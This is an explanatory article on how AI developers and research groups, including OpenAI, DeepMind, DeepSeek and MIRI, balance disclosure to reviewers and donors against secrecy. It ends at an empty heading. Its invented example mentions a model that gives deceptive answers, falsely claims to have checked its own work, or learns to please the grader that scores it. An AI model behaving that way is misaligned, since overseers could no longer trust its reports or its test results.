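# Disclosing AI research to funders and reviewers without enabling replication

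## What is held back, from whom, and why

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often have to convince outsiders that their work is sound and safe without revealing enough for somebody to copy it. Research institutes face this problem when they apply for grants, as do companies when they raise money, submit papers to journals or answer regulators. Secrecy can be justified, because a published method may help a competitor or a criminal, but it also prevents other scientists from repeating the work, which is largely how they catch one another's mistakes. Biologists who study dangerous pathogens and engineers whose work falls under export controls faced the same problem long before AI developers did.

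### Claims, evidence and methods

A technical document usually has three layers. The claim is what the developer wants the reader to believe. Often it is a safety claim, meaning a claim that a system, or the way people build or use it, keeps a stated risk acceptably low. The evidence is the tests and results that support the claim. The method is how the developer produced the result, including the training procedure and the data.

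A developer can publish the evidence while withholding the method. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. A doctor can judge whether a drug works without knowing how to make it. The comparison slightly overstates the case for secrecy, because drug regulators do examine the manufacturing process in confidence.

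Patent law has a test for whether a description is detailed enough to let others copy an invention. To get a US patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough that a person skilled in the field could make and use it without "undue" experimentation. *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's examiners' manual, explains that examiners weigh eight factors, including how much direction the inventor gives, whether there are working examples, how predictable the field is and what its practitioners already know.

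The more a patent claims, the more detail it must disclose. The drug company Amgen claimed all antibodies that bind to a certain protein and block its effect. It gave the amino acid sequences of only 26, while the class included millions, and the US Supreme Court held the claims invalid in *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023). The Court described a patent as a bargain in which the inventor gets temporary protection from competitors and the public gets the knowledge.

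Enabling detail is information that would let a competent outsider reproduce a method or result. How much a detail helps depends on the reader. The name of a technique alone may be enough for a rival laboratory with thousands of chips but useless to a student.

Trade secret law protects information without requiring its owner to publish or register it. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists three conditions for protection: the information is not common knowledge in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection can last indefinitely, but it ends if the information becomes generally known, and it gives no rights against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. Showing the secret to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement does not forfeit protection, so trade secrecy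 alone is a weak reason for refusing a reviewer who is willing to sign.

### Who is reading

Outsiders want different things from a developer, and their power to get them varies even more.

| Reader | What the reader must decide | What the reader can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Grant reviewers | Whether the work deserves money | Plans, past results and private briefings; the funder can refuse to pay, or pay only for work that the applicant will publish |
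| Investors | Whether the company is worth the price | Confidential answers before a private deal; from listed companies, whatever securities law requires |
| Journal and conference referees | Whether the evidence supports the paper's claims | Data, code or further experiments, on pain of rejection |
| Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's | Whether the safety claims match the internal record | Whatever their agreement with the company allows |
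| Regulators | Whether the developer is obeying the law | Documents and tests, as far as statute gives them the power |
| The public | Whether to use, trust or oppose the system | Almost nothing beyond what the developer or the law makes public |

Most of this power comes from being able to say no. A funder has little of it over an applicant with other donors, and a referee has none over a company that skips peer review and posts the paper on its own website.

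### Four reasons for withholding

The most obvious reason to withhold details is commercial advantage. Training a leading model is expensive, and a competitor who learns which choices worked can avoid much of the cost.

Developers also withhold information to prevent misuse. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information could help someone cause harm. Paul Scharre, a security analyst quoted in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, suggested that there may be a case for suppressing a harmful finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Publishing such a finding saves an attacker the most work.

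A developer may also worry, for reasons other than profit, that publishing will speed up rivals. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that indiscriminate publication favours the least cautious developers, and that a crowded race pushes everyone to cut corners on safety. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works only if the leading developers are the responsible ones. They add that developers can publish withheld work later but cannot undo publication.

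Export controls, government classification, privacy rules and contracts can all legally bar researchers from disclosing information. The strictest example is American nuclear weapons research, where information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created until officials formally release it.

A reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell which of these reasons explains it. Several may apply at once, since a training recipe can be a trade secret, help less careful rivals and be dangerous in the hands of criminals. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety. Developers also have an incentive to give the most respectable reason. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, lists a company protecting its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility" as one possible failure of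 publication policy.

Navaie proposes requiring developers to document each restriction they justify by an information hazard. A committee with at least one independent member would write down who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, and when to reconsider the restriction. A public log would show what kind of material is withheld and who approved the decision. This would make it riskier to give a false reason, but developers could still give one, since the lead researcher would sit on the committee and the public would still see none of the material.

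### An invented example

Suppose a developer announces that a new training method has cut a model's rate of deceptive answers from 12% to 4%.

A reviewer will first want to know how many questions the developer asked. With 25 questions, the result would mean three deceptive answers before and one after. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 4% to 30% and 1% to 20%, so the improvement could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions, the intervals would narrow to roughly 10–14% and 3–5%, and the improvement would be hard to attribute to chance.

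The reviewer also needs to know how the developer chose the questions, what counted as deceptive and which model served as the comparison, since almost any method looks good beside a weak enough baseline. The reviewer should also know what kinds of deception appear in the 40 deceptive answers that remain in the larger test. If the model falsely claims to have checked its own work in most of them, it has a serious fault that the average doesn't show.

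In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned needs like these into a checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the number and type of questions, the scoring, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. Most of these items would also apply to a test of deception, and hardly any would help someone replicate the research.

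Someone trying to replicate the work wants the training algorithm and its settings, the order of the stages, the dataset and the amount of computing power. A reviewer can do without these details for most purposes.

Some details, though, are as useful to the reviewer as to the copier, and they make the problem hard:

- The training data. If the test questions, or close relatives of them, were in the data, the model may have memorised the right answers. The data are also among the most valuable things a copier could get.
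- The grader. Suppose a second model rewarded honest-looking answers during training and the developer then used the same model to score the test. The first model may simply have learned to please it. To rule that out the reviewer has to know how the reward worked, which is the core of the method.
- The failed attempts. A developer who tried 30 variants and reported the best one has weaker evidence than one who tried a single variant. But a list of dead ends saves a competitor months, and WIPO notes that such "negative" information can itself be a trade secret.
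- The model itself. With access to it, a reviewer can run new tests, while a copier can train an imitation on its answers.

Developers also tend to withhold these details. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) consider a similar claim, that training on human ratings cuts a model's toxic output by 80%. To check it, a reader would need the training configuration, the model that scored answers during training, the evaluation software and the original model. Developers almost never release the scoring model or the evaluation software. According to a 2025 transparency index that the paper cites, no major developer adequately discloses the overlap between training and test data.

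The reviewer could shrink this group by writing new questions, putting them to the old and new models, and scoring the answers independently. That would largely deal with memorised answers and a compromised grader without revealing the training method. It would show that the new model deceives less often on those questions, but not that the training method was the cause. A grant reviewer deciding whether to fund more work on the method needs to know the cause, though a customer choosing a model may not care.

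McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show any remaining sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the public report. Several developers already share details of their tests with government AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and make the strength of a permitted claim depend on how much of the evidence reviewers can see. Under their proposal, authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who could not show their evidence even to a confidential panel could still describe their findings, but could not use them to argue that a model was safe to release.

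### From GPT-2 to unpublished safety research

For most of the 2010s, AI researchers were expected to publish their papers, their code and often their trained models. OpenAI broke with this on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), citing the risk of misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but said it hoped to limit their number and gain time for discussion.

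Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language-processing researchers had reacted largely negatively, and that some said OpenAI wanted publicity. In May OpenAI named its policy "staged release": it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. By August it had also given four research institutions the full model to study. Everyone else who wanted to examine the dangers had only the smaller versions. One developer of Grover, a similar model built to study fake news, thought restricting access was the greater danger because it kept researchers from preparing defences.

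The policy delayed copying but did not prevent it. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, gives the fullest account of the outsiders. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed and spent about 200 hours building a copy, using roughly $43,000 worth of computing that Google provided free. He estimated that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". He planned to release the copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original, but changed his mind after a safety researcher argued that a habit of caution among AI developers mattered more than this particular model.

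Two graduate students at Brown University released a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It is hard to say whether the nine months of caution achieved anything, since OpenAI would have found the same thing if the model had never been very dangerous.

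The dispute over GPT-2 was about releasing a model, while the newer one is about safety research that companies do not publish. Outsiders cannot measure how much of this research there is. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some work goes unpublished for reasons other than secrecy, since writing a paper takes time and many results are too small to justify it.

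The main argument for publishing is that a safety technique does the most good when every developer has it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for sharing methods and incident reports because laboratories would duplicate less work and the least careful of them would have better tools. Outside researchers could also find mistakes that a company's own staff had missed. A company that treats safety as a selling point has a commercial motive to keep to itself the work that others most need.

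The case against starts from safety research being potentially dual-use, meaning the same result can serve good and bad ends. Training on human ratings began largely as a way to make models behave as people intended, and it also helped turn them into profitable chatbots. Techniques that make a model obey its developer will also make it obey a malicious developer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, and asks researchers to include a short assessment of that risk in their papers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns of deliberate misuse, but opposes halting the research because badly controlled models already do harm.

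How much a developer can disclose depends largely on whether it can separate the part of a result that makes systems safer from the part that makes them more capable. Where it can't, laboratories could still share work privately with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Private sharing would spread good techniques, but grant reviewers, referees and the public would have no more to check than before.

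Publication also does not guarantee that anyone checks the work. Navaie examined ten published papers on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample is very small, one person coded it, and Navaie presents it only as a pilot for a larger study. Even so, the statistical upper limit on the share of papers citing such a check is about 28%, which suggests that independent checking is uncommon even for published work.

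## Research papers that report results without methods

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a lot about what the GPT-4 language model could do and almost nothing about how the company built it. OpenAI disclosed that the model was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text and then on human ratings to adjust its behaviour. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used, the make-up of the dataset and the details of the training method.

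OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding details, but didn't explain which reason applied to which detail. A model's parameter count is useful to a competitor, but it is hard to see how it would help a criminal. The safety reason makes more sense if OpenAI feared helping less careful developers catch up.

Anyone with access to GPT-4 could easily check some of its results, such as its score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, by setting it an exam of their own. But outsiders could not find out whether the model had seen OpenAI's exam questions in training. OpenAI found a minority of the exam problems in the training data, rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also admitted that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally been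 included in the training data, and left that test out. These admissions count in OpenAI's favour, but readers had to trust the whole check because repeating it requires the training data.

OpenAI also said it had forecast some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It fitted the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c* to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is the computing power, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. The published chart showed computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers could see how well the forecast worked without learning how much computing power OpenAI had used.

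OpenAI said it made the forecast shortly after training began and registered another, about coding problems, before training ended. The timing is the weak point, because OpenAI named no outsider who held a copy of either forecast. Giving a university a sealed copy in advance would have made the claim much stronger without revealing any secrets.

OpenAI promised to show further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value, but didn't name them or say when. It published the report itself, without peer review. By spring 2024, Google and Anthropic had roughly equally capable models. Nobody outside those companies can tell how much sooner they would have built them with OpenAI's methods.

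### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Nature* received the paper describing it, Abramson (2024), in December 2023 and published it on 8 May 2024 without the code or the trained model.

DeepMind still disclosed far more than OpenAI had. The AlphaFold 3 paper explains which parts of AlphaFold 2 the team replaced and how the new parts work. Its supplement outlines the algorithms in pseudocode, which a programmer still has to turn into working software. Scientists could run the program only through a website that limited them to non-commercial work and, at first, ten predictions a day.

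Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, a referee for the AlphaFold 3 paper, repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it during the review, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Six days after the paper was published, Dunbrack and other scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest. An early version of *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, noted that outsiders had extended AlphaFold 2's open code to design new proteins.

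Their most serious complaint was that the website would not accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how proteins bind them was one of the paper's central claims. The Fraser Lab, run by one of the letter's authors, wrote that the site handled only 20 natural metabolites and ions, and that outsiders could not even reproduce the paper's figures. The site also limited each user to ten jobs a day, so testing the program on 1,000 structures would take one user 100 days. Dunbrack told GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* that a cell biologist could get by with a few manual jobs, but that researchers who develop methods need to run predictions in bulk.

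DeepMind's stated reason was commercial. Its head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, spoke of "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", referring to DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs (Undark, 2024). *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs many factors when authors withhold code, including biosecurity, and may accept pseudocode instead. According to the Undark opinion article, DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason, so the journal seems to have offered a more respectable explanation on the company's behalf.

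*Nature* also defended its decision in an editorial. The Fraser Lab replied that companies want the journal's stamp of approval, and dismissed as a "canard" the argument that they will stop publishing if they have to follow the same rules as everyone else. The argument has some force, since the rival programs that followed drew on the published description, but it doesn't explain why the referees had to go without the code. *Nature* could have asked DeepMind to show them the code under a confidentiality agreement, without revealing it to competitors.

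Under pressure, DeepMind quickly promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the trained model, and only on request. IndiaAI reported that academics could now run the program on potential drugs, which the website had prevented.

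By then others had already copied much of the work. Turning the pseudocode into a comparable program took months, as the protesters had predicted. Chai Discovery, a San Francisco start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* describes its restrictions as similar to DeepMind's, and notes that Ligo Biosciences had released a version with only some of AlphaFold 3's abilities but no restrictions. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could use freely.

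OpenFold3, a larger open project, followed in October 2025, 17 months after the paper. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported that five drug companies had already agreed to train it jointly on their private data without revealing the data to one another. Secrecy gave Isomorphic a head start of perhaps four to six months over competent imitators. The head start would probably have lasted longer if DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 on private data. DeepMind used public databases of protein structures, so imitators already had the data, which is usually the hardest part to get.

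### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. In September, *Nature* published a revised paper on R1 along with the referees' reports. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

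The referees could run the model themselves, which Dunbrack could not do with AlphaFold 3. DeepSeek added information about three things in response to the referees' comments.

- **Safety.** DeepSeek added an evaluation that used both public tests and its own. It found that openly released models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, as Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported. A company that gives its models away has little reason to advertise that finding.
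- **Contamination.** The worry here was that the training data might contain test questions, or answers copied from a competitor's model. DeepSeek stated that R1 had not learned from other models' reasoning. It conceded that the base model underneath R1 had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web.
- **Training.** DeepSeek described the kinds of data it had used. It put the cost at about $294,000, with a final run of 80 hours on 512 Nvidia chips, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*.

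The final run used about 41,000 chip-hours, which comes to roughly $82,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, so most of the $294,000 total went on earlier stages. The total also leaves out the base model, for which DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. Without this extra detail, a reader could easily have concluded that $294,000 was enough to train a leading model from scratch.

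The referees also got DeepSeek to tone down language that made the model sound human. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Scientific American that it is very hard to judge the risks of such systems unless developers share this much.

DeepSeek did not release the full training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a published critique of DeepSeek's article, which was criticized for opaque data disclosure, work that was hard to reproduce and limited safety testing. The missing data matter most for the claim about copying from competitors. Referees can confirm that a model solves maths problems by testing it, but even full access to the finished model cannot prove what was absent from its training.

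| | GPT-4 | AlphaFold 3, at publication | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | General type only | Detailed description and pseudocode | Detailed description |
| Access to the model | Through OpenAI's own services | Limited website | Free download |
| Training data | Public and licensed text, otherwise unidentified | Mostly public databases | Kinds of data described |
| Referees | None | Had no code | Could run the model |
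| Time until others had something comparable | About a year | About four months | None, since DeepSeek gave the model away |

R1 shows that referees can get useful safety evidence from an AI company. It is weak evidence that they could get it from a secretive one, because DeepSeek had already given away its most valuable asset and so had much less to protect.

### Are developers becoming more secretive?

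The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it adequately disclosed.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Companies that prepared their own reports |
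|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | None (researchers gathered public information) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 contacted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 contacted |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025 and two scored higher. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

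The 17-point fall in the average score exaggerates how much developers' behaviour changed. The researchers made several questions harder in 2025, and only 9 of the 100 stayed the same. They also scored a different set of companies. Many developers gained points in 2024 by disclosing new facts in the reports they prepared for the index, and fewer took part in 2025. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, which had one of the highest scores, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

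Companies disclose least about what goes into their models. Of the 34 points available for data, computing power and other inputs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three at most, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. A company can also let people download a model and still disclose little about it. DeepSeek scored 32 overall for R1, though the researchers who scored it gathered most of their information before the *Nature* paper came out.

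A company with a low score may still have good safety evidence, because the index also awards points for disclosing water use, organisation charts and the number of users, which a safety reviewer can mostly do without. The more worrying finding for a reviewer is that companies often publish the results of risk tests without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Wan and colleagues now count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and the prompts, but publishing these could be dangerous for a test about biological weapons.

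### Reporting a test without publishing its contents

In STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria for model reports, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. McCaslin's team consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' testing, and dropped or changed criteria that would have exposed sensitive material.

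If a criterion still touches on something sensitive, the developer can redact part of the information. For example, every report should include a sample question and answer, but the developer may hide the dangerous parts as long as readers can see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about making a pathogen more dangerous. They remove the pathogen's name and the genetic changes, and replace the laboratory procedure with a note that four steps, about 600 words, are missing. They also state that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. Readers learn what sort of task the model faced and how detailed a good answer had to be, but get no help in carrying out the task.

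Some material, such as the tricks testers used to get round a model's safeguards, is too sensitive even for that. The developer loses no marks for leaving it out if the report includes a statement from an independent body and confirms that the body saw this specific information. A vague assurance that outside experts were consulted would not be enough.

Developers can meet some of the most useful reporting criteria without revealing anything that would help someone copy their work. STREAM asks developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one invented example, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and that a higher score would call for more testing. Committing to a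 number in advance stops the developer from explaining away a bad result.

STREAM has two main weaknesses. It lets developers withhold anything they believe would reveal proprietary methods or endanger national security, so it relies heavily on their honesty. It also grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for candidly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe.

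### A proposed rule for safety claims

STREAM is voluntary, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argued in May 2026 that NeurIPS should make disclosure a condition of publication for what they call frontier AI safety claims. These are published claims about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, if the claims are likely to influence regulation, technical standards or purchasing. A model counts as highly capable if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The rule would also cover papers on smaller models that report any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems or deceiving people strategically.

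The rule would apply to conclusions, not to bare numbers. "The model refused 94% of harmful requests" is only a measurement, but it becomes a safety claim if the paper uses it as evidence that the model is ready for release.

The evidence authors must supply depends on the claim. For a refusal rate, reviewers would need the harmful requests, the instructions for judging the answers, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. For a claim that outside testers found no meaningful help with weapons, they would need the testing procedure, the level of help that would have counted as meaningful and the reason for choosing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that standards of evidence are currently lower for more serious claims. Researchers who publish an ordinary image-recognition result typically share their code and trained model, while a company that claims its model is of no use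 for making weapons may offer only a few paragraphs of prose. A partly innocent explanation is that evidence about weapons is more dangerous to publish than evidence about image recognition.

The proposal deals with sensitive evidence by sorting it into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public, the default | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
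| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions | Strong claims, with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background only; the claim cannot justify releasing a model |

The panel would have five to seven members, mainly from universities and government AI safety institutes, with no recent funding from AI companies. They would examine the evidence on a secure system, without keeping copies, and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. The first trial would cover at most five papers a year, each requiring 40 to 60 hours of work.

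In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its model gives too little help with weapons to cross a danger threshold, based on its answers to 2,400 test prompts, which another AI model graded. The panel accepts the claim but reports that the grader disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample of answers. If that rate held across the whole test, about 190 grades would be in doubt, which could matter a lot if the model were close to the threshold. The public would learn this from the panel's statement without seeing any of the prompts.

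Some evidence may be too dangerous to share, a problem journals have faced before, notably with two papers on bird flu in 2011. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that the controlled and restricted tiers do not require public release. Their example of evidence too dangerous even for a panel is a live test of whether a model helps people to make weapons. But STREAM already assumes that government institutes can safely see details of biological tests. If they can, very little should need the restricted tier, and a company that puts its main safety claim there should have to explain why no government institute could see the evidence.

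The proposal is less clear about commercial secrets. Public release is the default unless it would create a risk of misuse or a security, privacy or legal problem, and commercial harm isn't a listed exception. Yet Vishwarupe and colleagues say that a single reviewer could examine "proprietary but non-hazardous" testing systems in confidence, which suggests that commercial secrecy can sometimes justify withholding information from the public.

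Reviewers need to see the method mainly when a paper claims that a particular training method made a model safer, because they cannot check that claim without it. Many companies would probably refuse to show it, and would then have to report the improvement without crediting the method.

Leaks and conflicts of interest are harder to rule out. The people best able to judge this evidence often have ties to the companies that produce it, so stricter independence rules leave fewer qualified reviewers. Hiding the developer's identity from the panel also seems unlikely to work reliably, since an expert with access to a leading model could often guess who made it.

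Companies could also avoid the rule by not submitting papers to NeurIPS, as OpenAI did when it published the GPT-4 report itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that developers want the prestige of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a developer's refusal to show the evidence even in confidence. DeepMind and DeepSeek evidently wanted that prestige. But *Nature* had the same bargaining power over DeepMind and published AlphaFold 3 anyway, so a rule at NeurIPS would work only if the organisers were willing to reject an important paper. Even then, it would not cover the model reports in which companies make most of their safety claims.

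## Donors and grant reviewers: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's undisclosed research

Donors usually have to fund research before anyone knows whether it will work, whereas referees judge finished results. A donor's best guide is often what the researchers have produced recently. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then based in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Seventeen months later it announced that it had received the largest grant in its history.

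### What MIRI kept secret

MIRI studies how to make smarter-than-human AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Before 2017 its research was mostly mathematics and philosophy. One of its best-known results is logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI published it, so other mathematicians could check it.

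In 2017 MIRI began a programme that relied much more on writing software. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that the group wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training AI, which gradually adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting models are hard to understand, and MIRI hoped to build systems whose workings would be clear from the start. Soares added that staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, and that their programs would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He gave few other technical details.

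Soares called the goal "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As an example, he said that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about adding eight to infinity, while a student today can learn to reason about it correctly. Progress of this kind is hard to measure even when researchers publish everything. Soares conceded that, for the moment, the case for MIRI's work rested mainly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

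MIRI called its new policy "nondisclosed-by-default", the reverse of usual scientific practice. Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

One of MIRI's reasons for withholding its research was that the findings might help people build more powerful AI before anyone could control it. Soares compared two kinds of discovery, using interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing a similar discovery about AI would be safe. Probability theory, however, became central to the development of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell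 in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble, and thought that finding out could take years.

MIRI also believed that secrecy helped its staff think. Researchers who expected to publish avoided ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. These were the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI offered no comparison of what they produced with and without secrecy.

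The remaining, more ordinary reasons were that explaining half-formed ideas takes time and that Soares doubted outsiders would get much from them. He pointed out that physicists did not need to read Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.

Most of these are reasons not to publish, and they hardly apply to showing the work to one reviewer in confidence. A mathematician who signed a confidentiality agreement and spent a week in MIRI's office would have taken up little of the staff's time. Concern about dangerous ideas didn't rule this out either, since MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing particular findings with groups it trusted.

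The claim that the results were too immature to be useful is also in some tension with the claim that they might be too dangerous to release. Both could be true, because an idea that is useless today may lead to something powerful in ten years. The combination was still awkward for donors, because a group that had achieved nothing could give the same account.

Soares said he expected the policy to make recruiting harder and to leave MIRI with less useful criticism from other scientists. He also expected fundraising to be harder, because donors would struggle to tell "whether our work is worth supporting". He said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it could do so now partly because money had become less of a constraint.

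### What donors could still see

MIRI did not go silent. In December 2019, when it asked the public for $1 million, MIRI published:

- a budget of about $6.8 million for 2020, up from around $6 million in 2019
- the names and backgrounds of new staff, who would bring the research team to 20
- plans for ten recruitment workshops, after eight in 2019
- a list of the year's public papers, including *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about how a trained model can end up pursuing a goal different from the one its developers trained it for
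- a short progress report from Soares on the undisclosed research.

Donors could learn a good deal from all this about how MIRI spent its money, but only the progress report dealt with the secret programme. Soares wrote that progress had been "slower than expected" and that he was disappointed by how few exciting results there were, but he felt a little less confused each week and expected better results before too long. As an example, he said the staff might notice that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which he did not identify.

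Few charities admit to disappointment while asking for money, so the report deserves some credit for honesty. But it was weak evidence of progress, because people tend to feel less confused both when they are getting closer to the truth and when they have become comfortable with a mistaken theory.

A cautious donor could have valued the secret research at nothing and asked whether the public papers alone justified the budget. This guards against paying for an empty promise, but it undervalues an honest charity. If half of a $7 million budget funded secret research, the donor would compare $3.5 million worth of visible work with the full $7 million and conclude that the charity was half as productive as it really was. MIRI also warned that its public work was not representative of the whole.

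### Donors who stayed away

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120, according to *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, compared with $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the secrecy or no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI noted that a review of the year's alignment research had prominently raised the same objections.

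No one can say how much of the shortfall was due to secrecy. MIRI listed seven other possible causes, including a fall in the value of cryptocurrency since 2017, changes to American tax law and bad luck with big donors. Nobody gave more than $100,000 that year. The largest drop came between 2017 and 2018, when cryptocurrency prices had collapsed.

The donors who objected faced a dilemma. A research group that publishes nothing may have found something dangerous, found nothing, or persuaded itself that a dead end is promising. Even clever people can spend years on a bad idea, particularly if nobody outside the group can argue with them. But if donors refuse to fund any research they can't read, they give scientists a financial reason to publish things that would be better kept secret.

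### Funders who paid anyway

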